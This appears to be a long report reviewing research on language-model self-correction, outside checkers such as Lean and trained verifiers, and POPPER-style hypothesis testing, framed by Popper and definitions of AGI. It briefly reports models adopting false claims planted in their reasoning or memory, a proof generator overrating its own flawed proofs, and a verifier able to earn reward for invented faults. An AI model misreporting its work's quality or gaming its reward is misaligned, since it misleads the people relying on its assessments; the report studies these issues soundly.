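A single self-correction score doesn't show whether a model is bad at noticing errors, locating them or repairing them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to measure these abilities separately. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, all much weaker than the best models of 2026, and collected the wrong solutions. Each model then judged whether its solution was correct and, separately, revised it. In another test, the model identified the step it thought was wrong and then revised the solution using that hint.

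| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 66% | 70% | 94% |
| Number of wrong solutions | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Wrong solutions it judged to be wrong | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Fixed when asked to revise | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Fixed with its own hint | 15% | 13% | 27% |
| Fixed over up to three rounds | 68% | 61% | 20% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed nearly three times as many solutions as it recognised as wrong. It probably just solved the problem again and sometimes got a different answer. In Popper's schema, by contrast, criticism shows what is wrong with a guess before another replaces it.

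GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because Li asked only about wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100% on this test but be useless as a critic. For the same reason, the table does not show how many right answers these models would have changed to wrong ones, so we cannot use the formula to determine whether revision would have raised their accuracy.

The results with hints suggest that the models were bad at locating errors. For the two weaker models, a hint roughly halved the number of repairs, presumably because it often pointed to the wrong step. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat made 8 repairs out of 30 with hints and only 5 without. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from 2024 by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, whose models could repair an error once someone had told them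 where it was, but could not find it themselves. The Duhem–Quine problem would lead us to expect this, since a wrong final answer shows only that some step is wrong.

Li's main claim is an "accuracy–correction paradox", in which the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests this is because a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. DeepSeek-Chat more often misread the problem or reasoned wrongly about it. The explanation is plausible, and the result is not very paradoxical, because a good solver has already avoided the errors that are easy to fix. But the evidence is thin, because DeepSeek-Chat fixed only 5 errors out of 30 and the uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap. Zhang's figures also include a counterexample. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B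 got about 80% of the arithmetic problems right at first and fixed 48% of the rest, a larger share than Llama-3.1-8B, which was much less accurate at first.

### The same error from another author

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't check what it has written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same wrong statement in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply. In the other, the user suggests 3. One model didn't correct the 3 in its own reply but told the user that the answer was 2, so it clearly didn't lack the knowledge to correct itself.

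Tsui did this with 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school problems with an inserted mistake in the reasoning, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. The measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means that a model recovers from errors in its own text as often as from errors in the user's, and 100% means that it recovers only from the user's. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, had small or negative blind spots.

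The likely cause of the blind spot is the training data. Developers train models on example answers that are mostly polished, and Tsui found that the typical example in several common collections contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training can also reduce the blind spot. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot fell from 97% to 35% after Tsui trained it on 5,306 pieces of written reasoning from one of these collections. It then reached the right answer in 36% of cases after its own error and in 56% after the user's.

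Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Tsui also looked for a pattern in the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that differed between their own text and a user's. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's text made the models correct more of the inserted errors. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it seems to work in some other way.

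These experiments show that models can fail to correct an error even when they know enough to do so. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because Tsui chose the errors, including many that the model would not have made itself. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and overlooked, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

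Chen and colleagues varied the apparent author more widely. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of nine models and three kinds of problem. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected none of the false arithmetic claims in its own reasoning, but rejected 87% of them when they appeared as memory entries. In 10 of the 12 combinations, attributing the claim to at least one of the other sources clearly raised the rejection rate, and the most effective source raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

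Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the improvement did not come just from drawing attention to the claim. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to point out the false sum. Popper thought that putting ideas into words made it possible to criticize them. A language model's reasoning is already in words, but these models seldom rejected a claim openly unless it seemed to come from another source.

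Chen and colleagues counted how often a model named the false claim and rejected it, but changing the label had little effect on how often the final answer was right. When asked to audit their reasoning, the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. The weakness is therefore more in explicit criticism than in getting answers right, though it still matters because an unmarked error can mislead the model or a person who later reads the record. Each combination had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the false claim before being asked for an audit.

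In a separate test, the label did affect the answers. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, a false claim inserted into its own reasoning ended up in the final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% for the same claim from outside. Instructing the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it raised the 3.3% to 70%.

### Tasks that make checking easy

Stav and colleagues argue that whether self-correction works depends on the task. They tested five models, the strongest of which was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found the largest gains on a logic problem called SAT. The model has to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list comes out true. Suppose that the clauses are:

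- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

If a model makes all three variables true, the third clause fails. Checking this only requires reading each clause in turn. The failed clause also narrows down the error, because at least one of B and C has to change. Making C false would break the second clause, but making B false satisfies all three. Errors in SAT are therefore easy to notice and narrow down, and the model can check each repair in the same way.

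Stav and colleagues report the outcomes for initially right and initially wrong answers as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the share of answers that were initially right or wrong, respectively, gives the two rates in the revision formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The Gemini model tested on Humanity's Last Exam was the older 2.5 Pro.

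| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers fixed | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Revision raised every model's accuracy on both tasks, but it can't have worked the same way on each. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5%. After revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of the others, so accuracy rose only because far more of its first answers were wrong than right. A model that ignored its first answer and tried again might produce much the same result, since some questions are easier than others.

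On SAT, the same model kept all its right answers and replaced most of its wrong ones, so it could evidently tell them apart. Comparing how often a model changes right and wrong answers is the better test of criticism, because a model that finds errors should change the wrong ones much more often.

The instructions may explain part of the contrast. For the exam, the models had to write a critique of their answer before revising it, which may have pushed them to find fault, whereas for SAT they only had to look at the answer again. Few of the models' first answers on the exam were right, so the percentages in the last column are also uncertain.

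A third test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, mixes many kinds of reasoning puzzle. Two language models rated how easy the answers in each part were to check, and revision tended to help more on the parts rated easier. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained little overall, going from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended questions and from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice ones. It fixed only 9% of its errors on the open-ended questions, the lowest share of the five models, as Li's paradox predicts. But it fixed 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the second-highest share, and on SAT it fixed all of its few errors.

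Revision can help language models on tasks with no clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Four of five models improved their scores when asked to reconsider their clues. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Rejecting nearly every clue gives no information about what is wrong with any of them.

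### How training produces second thoughts

Developers have tried to build self-correction into models through reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and a right one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The method subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, 0.43. The right solutions then score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the text of solutions with positive scores more likely and the text of the others less likely.

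Training can make rechecking more common without rewarding it directly. If solutions that stop to recheck a step reach the right answer more often than others, they score better on average, and the model learns to recheck more often. Training may also spread useless phrases that happen to appear in correct solutions.

Zhang mentions two other methods that aim at correction more directly. SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at the same problem. S²R (2025) rewards the steps of checking and correcting as well as the result. If training rewards only the last attempt, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer as by correcting a mistake, which would make it more accurate but no better at correcting itself.

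In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to what looked like moments of insight in its R1 models. A model would write something like "Wait" in the middle of a solution and re-evaluate its work, sometimes before reaching the right answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether such moments help. They trained three small models with GRPO and saved copies during training. They collected more than a million solutions to crossword clues, competition mathematics and sliding-block puzzles, and used another language model to mark changes of strategy.

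Only about 6% of the solutions contained such a change of strategy, and it did not become more common during training. The smallest model, which produced most of the data, changed strategy most often in the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved. This makes its overall accuracy, 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without, a misleading comparison. In mathematics alone, it was right 14% of the time with a change and 33% without. Even among attempts at the same problem, accuracy was six to eight points lower when the solution contained a change of strategy.

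This still does not show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy mainly when its attempt is already going badly. The evidence against a special moment of insight is stronger than the evidence that changing strategy does harm, but it is weaker for large models. For DeepSeek-R1, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give inconsistent rates of strategy changes, no more than 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

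They also made the smallest model reconsider every answer, which raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32% to 41%. It corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if it starts below about 50%.

### Criticism or habit?

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer. The models ranged from small ones to DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 685 billion weights, and each wrote 3,427 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. They often kept working after the first answer and reached an answer several more times before stopping. More than 90% of these further passes repeated the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra work made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised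 accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

This suggests that checking is mostly a habit, but the figures make it look less useful than it is. When most first answers are right, a good check will usually confirm them, so it should be judged by how many wrong answers it catches. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at what a detector labelled its first answer, it averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7% when they let it finish. The later passes therefore removed about a fifth of the remaining errors, net of any right answers they spoiled, which is a modest but real improvement. However, the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what a good critic would do.

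Kang and colleagues also studied where the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from by comparing two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion, before and after it. Better first answers added 7.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one, while better use of later passes added only 0.1 and 0.3. In another experiment, they trained two models on sets of solutions in which the share with a wrong answer followed by a right one ranged from none to all. Varying this share made no consistent difference to how often the models corrected their own wrong answers.

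These studies measured self-correction only after the first answer, so the improvement in first answers may include some self-correction. If a model miscalculates in the third line, corrects the mistake in the fifth and then reaches the right answer, the figures record only a correct first answer. The results are therefore strong evidence that reviewing a finished answer adds little, but they don't show how much these models correct while working towards one.

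Tsui's training reduced the blind spot, whereas Kang and colleagues found no improvement from examples of correction. The two results are compatible because Tsui inserted errors that the model could often recognise, while Kang and colleagues measured the model's own errors. Training can teach a model to correct an error that it already knows enough to recognise, but this doesn't supply the missing idea when the model has misunderstood the problem.

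A model's checking can be criticism even if the model learned it through rewards. People learn to check their work from teachers who mark it, and Popper did not judge ideas by their origin. A check counts as criticism if it can reject the answer and does so more often when the answer is wrong. By this standard, the models' revisions on SAT were criticism, but most of Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions on the exam were not. Reasoning models in mathematics fall in between, because their later passes catch errors but miss most of those that remain.

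Most of this evidence comes from models weaker than the best models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the detailed comparisons, made so few errors on some tasks that its rates are uncertain. Newer models may detect more of their errors, but they also have more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones, so a low rate of false alarms matters more for them.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reports an experiment on whether six frontier models can explain their mistakes about authors' ages. It compares each model's explanation with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanation can be inconsistent with them. A model may therefore explain a mistake fluently without having identified the cause, and a repair based on that explanation could leave the cause in place.

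## Criticism supplied by tests, tools and other agents

A language model that is poor at finding its own mistakes may do much better when something else finds them. Programmers can run the code it writes, mathematicians can pass its proofs to a checking program, and developers can train a second model to mark its answers. If these checks catch enough errors, a machine could do most intellectual work while meeting only the weak requirement, that something corrects its errors.

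### Why checking can be easier than producing

To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, a person can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn until one divides it evenly. The 23rd prime, 83, is the first that does, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

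This gap makes poor guessers useful. If each attempt at a problem is right with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A program that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer in 1,000 tries, and a perfect checker will pick it out. A checker that also accepts 1% of wrong answers is much less help, because it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one.

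Many claims about the world are harder to check than to make. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that running a program can refute it at once. An agent that reanalyses old data has no such test for a claim about biology. They gave two agents the same American health survey and required both to use defensible methods. One had to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no relation. Both succeeded. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, a small but statistically significant effect. The second found practically no effect.

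The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's margin of error includes the first agent's estimate. But someone who saw only one of the analyses could have rerun its code, got the same numbers and still been misled. Finding out whether vitamin D affects mood requires an experiment, such as giving it to some people and not others, which takes far longer than writing the analysis.

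### Proofs that a computer can check

Outside criticism is most reliable in mathematics, where software can check proofs. Lean is a proof checker with its own programming language, in which an author states a theorem and writes out its proof in full detail. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed. This helps the author locate the error, but the author still has to repair it.

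Models need a critic of this kind. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems that had no published solutions. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts who read them found only two correct. OpenAI entered newer models and thought at least six of their proofs were probably right. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

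On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 families. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said some results without a Lean proof might be wrong.

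OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics papers within a day and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. In either case, the sign error was still there when the papers were published, although it is the kind of error that Lean catches.

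The later verdicts are mixed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that Lean had not checked. Other mathematicians could not follow the papers they read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results and got the response that it was "a serious hallucination". She does not report any faulty step identified by the model, and other mathematicians can do little with such a verdict without one.

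Even when Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians must still judge the result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes. They must also check that the theorem in Lean is the one the paper claims to prove. Another kind of error occurred in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, corrected him, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The announcement would have been false even if Lean had accepted every one of those proofs.

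The checker also affects how much the model's failures matter. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. With 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, the model probably failed at most of what it tried. That does little harm for proofs checked in Lean, but where OpenAI relied on weaker checks, a low success rate makes it more likely that wrong proofs got through. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too.

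Writing a proof in Lean takes time, which may be why so many manuscripts lack one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

### A trained critic that has its own critic

Lean cannot read a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do so. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. A complete proof earned 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's faults and gives it a mark. Its reward was

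1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. So the mathematicians also marked the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark. After they made the verifier's reward depend on this judgement as well, the average quality score of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself produced the quality scores, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than a comparison by experts would have been.

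Next they trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would mark highly. When they asked the generator to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, much as models do in tests of intrinsic self-correction. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too. Leaving aside a condition on format, the reward was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its critique)

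A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it rates the proof as worthless and describes the faults accurately, it receives 0.24. A perfect proof receives 0.76 if the generator rates it worthless and 1 if the generator rates it perfect. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting the proof.

People did less of the marking as training went on. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults the verifier reported. A proof received full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

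For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then used the critiques to rewrite the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or up to 16 times. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

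If each check has a 20% chance of spotting a certain flaw and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.8^64, or less than one in a million. But all 64 may miss it if the model has a misconception that hides it. The expert marks suggest that this seldom happened on competition problems, where the methods are well known. They are weaker evidence about research, where a shared misconception is more likely.

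The same model wrote the proofs and criticised them. The criticism had at first come from human experts but was now part of the system, so an outside critic can be a step towards building a machine that meets the middle requirement, at least for proofs of this kind. The model did not meet the strong requirement, because people had written the marking scheme and the model could not change it.

### Multiplying the evidence from several tests

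In empirical science a critic has to design tests as well as read arguments. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent called POPPER for this purpose. A user gives it a hypothesis, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The agent tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is that the gene has no such effect. It works in rounds:

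1. A language model proposes a statement that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and a way to test it.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards the test if the null hypothesis does not really imply the statement.
3. A second agent writes and runs the code for the test. The result is a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the statement is true.
4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value, which is larger the more strongly the data count against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
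5. If the product reaches 1/α, the agent rejects the null hypothesis and declares the user's hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set limit.

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The conversion in step 4 is

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the product unchanged, a smaller one raises it and a larger one lowers it. In the ZAP70 example the agent completed three tests:

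| What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins linked to interleukin-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether the genes are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Rare variants of ZAP70 and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

If α is 0.1, the threshold is 10, so the agent stops after the last test and rejects the null hypothesis. (Huang and colleagues give the final product as 30.78. This is what one gets by counting another test, which the agent did not complete, as a further 0.5.)

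Multiplying e-values is like placing a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes all her money on each test, and the e-value is the factor by which her money is multiplied. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so on average she ends with no more than a dollar. No matter when she chooses to stop, her chance of having reached ten dollars is therefore at most 10%. Ordinary p-values do not give this protection to someone who keeps testing until a result looks good. With five independent tests of a true null hypothesis, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.1 is 41%.

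To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real data sets so that the null hypothesis was true. With α set to 0.1, POPPER wrongly rejected it in 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of cases on three collections of hypotheses. It validated 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. A version that combined p-values by Fisher's older method made errors in 17% to 31% of cases. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one of the collections but took almost ten times as long, though nine people are too few for a precise comparison.

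The guarantee depends on the language model's judgement. Without the relevance checker, the error rate rose to as much as 34%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate reached 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. The formula assumes that the null hypothesis implies every statement the agent tests and that the p-values are valid. A weaker model breaks these assumptions more often.

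Huang and colleagues warn that even at the intended error rate, many validated hypotheses may be false. If a laboratory submitted 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 were true, an agent with a 10% error rate and a 60% chance of detecting a true hypothesis would validate 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones.

Despite its name, the agent departs from Popper's method. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses, whereas the agent tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no effect, and counts success as support for the hypothesis being tested. It never refutes that hypothesis and at worst reports that it did not validate it. Other explanations may also fit the data, since two genes may be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other. Fa and Culjak, who admire the agent, add that it has only analysed existing data, so it has not carried out the experiments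 that could distinguish between such explanations.

### More tests, but few new explanations

An agent could instead hold several rival explanations and choose tests that might refute one of them. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a procedure of this kind with other aids in a simulated world. An agent first learns a theory in which every object it sees is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The theory is exactly right in the introductory cases but then begins to fail, because several objects can belong to one hidden individual that serves them in turn, like one clerk running three counters. The agent has 200 actions to investigate, though a scripted solution needs only 39. It must then predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

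Eleven models played without special aids. When they were not told about the hidden individuals, they rejected the original assumption in their notes in 46% of attempts on average, but none proposed hidden individuals instead.

Li and colleagues then tried three aids with five of the models. Self-critique made the agent periodically rewrite a summary of its best account, its open puzzles and the beliefs that evidence had contradicted. Falsification made it keep rival accounts and screen each test by asking which of them it could refute. An evolutionary method varied a set of candidate explanations and kept those that best fitted past events. On average, self-critique added 0.23 findings out of the 18 available in the world, falsification added 0.26 and evolution added 0.18, and each of these gains could be due to chance. Falsification did change how the agents worked, reducing the number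 of attempts in which the agent never intervened in the world from 18 out of 39 to 5 out of 39.

We would expect something like this from Popper's theory, since a refutation shows that a theory is wrong without supplying a better one. But the models had difficulties besides a missing idea. When Li and colleagues gave them a document describing the hidden individuals, the models intervened about three times as often but made only about one more finding. They also had trouble combining evidence from different parts of the world.

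Two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its developer's own agent software, made 7.6 and 7.1 findings, compared with an average of 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. Neither proposed the hidden individuals without help or got all three readings right within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Fable 5.1 made the exact prediction once, when it had both the document and conveniently arranged evidence. Nobody has measured how well people do at the same task, so these scores do not show how far the systems are from human ability.

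### Good reviews that the agents could not use

In real research the critic's standards are harder to write down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

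The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents had plenty of criticism available. Each could send its draft to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. For example, it objected that one paper had tested hand-picked personality traits, and that a negative result for six statistics did not rule out others. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the authoring agents treated them all as about equally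 important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again with better data. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools.

Researchers can always escape an objection to a paper by claiming less, but Popper would not have counted that as progress. The agents were also too quick to accept refutations. They began with ambitious hypotheses, dropped them after tests on small data sets, and settled for weaker ones. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Yet the agents could correct particular errors. When a new experiment seemed to overturn one agent's main result, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake.

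The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same problems. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good.

### Scientists need outside critics too

No scientist catches all her own mistakes. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's testimony and expertise. Popper thought that science owed its objectivity to scientists' public criticism of one another, and he did not expect any single scientist to be free of bias. If a physicist who relies on colleagues to find her errors is still generally intelligent,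 it seems unfair to demand more of a machine, and the weak requirement would then be enough.

Outside critics do not have to be very good. AI research has advanced quickly even though its peer review is inconsistent. In two experiments, the organisers of NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

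A follower of Popper can reply that criticism corrects nothing until someone understands it and decides what to do. A referee's report is itself a conjecture, and the physicist may accept it, rebut it, or realise that it points to a different fault from the one the referee had in mind. Even when Lean rejects a step, the author has to work out whether the proof lacks an argument or the theorem is false. The NeurIPS agents are good evidence for this reply, because they had many of the right objections in plain words but did not see which ones mattered.

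This shows that something has to weigh the criticism, but it could be another program. A supervising model could have ranked the objections and restarted the agent. A defender of the middle requirement can then count both programs as one system that corrects itself. That is reasonable, because the difference between one program and two can be small. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one model does both jobs. Counting them together also makes the requirement easier to meet, because a model connected to Lean would correct itself in this sense when it writes proofs. The important disagreement is therefore about cases in which people weigh the criticism.

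Thomas argues that people supply much of the apparent creativity in conversations with language models. In his view, the person and the model can create an explanation together, but the model's part is "borrowed intelligence" because the person supplies both the conjectures and the criticism.

If he is right, models should do much worse when nobody steers them. The NeurIPS agents fit this prediction. The researchers intervened only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, and the papers were poor. The mathematical manuscripts fit it less well. The Free Press Journal reports that most came from one fixed procedure, so people probably did not guide the model through each proof. Where Lean has checked a proof, its validity does not depend on a human critic. People did choose which results to publish. They may also have supplied the questions, although Infobae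 reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

Thomas's claim is therefore strongest where no fixed test can settle whether an answer is good. In those cases, people can remain the critics only as long as they can keep up with the volume of work and follow the arguments. A mathematician, for example, cannot criticise a manuscript they do not understand. Sutton had this limit in mind when he argued that programs must verify their own knowledge. Marchal and colleagues warn that human review of AI agents' work may become obsolete, and they want agents whose claims people can test and refute.

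## Objections to making self-correction a necessary condition

This report has already mentioned the objections that other programs or people can correct a machine from outside, and that a Bayesian can revise beliefs without refuting them. Further objections concern the definition of AGI, the history of life, human fallibility, the limits of computation and the record of AI since 2012. Some challenge the weak requirement, that something must correct a general intelligence's errors. Others challenge only the middle requirement, that it must correct its own errors, or the strong requirement, that it must also correct its own standards, goals and range of hypotheses.

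### A table with every answer in it

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its makers have listed every possible conversation up to a certain length and stored a sensible reply to each. The machine never detects or corrects a mistake. But if the stored replies are good enough, it can do any task that people can set and answer in writing. It would then be an AGI in the performance sense without meeting the middle requirement.

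The makers would presumably have corrected many errors while filling in the table, which would satisfy the weak requirement. But they could also have filled it in at random and been lucky. So none of the three requirements is logically necessary for AGI in the performance sense.

Nobody could build the table, because 26 letters and a space can form 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A defender can therefore limit the requirement to machines that somebody could build. This makes it an engineering claim, which needs evidence about real machines. The table's impossible size doesn't show that buildable machines need self-correction, because a pocket calculator is far smaller than a table of all the sums it can do, and it never checks its answers either.

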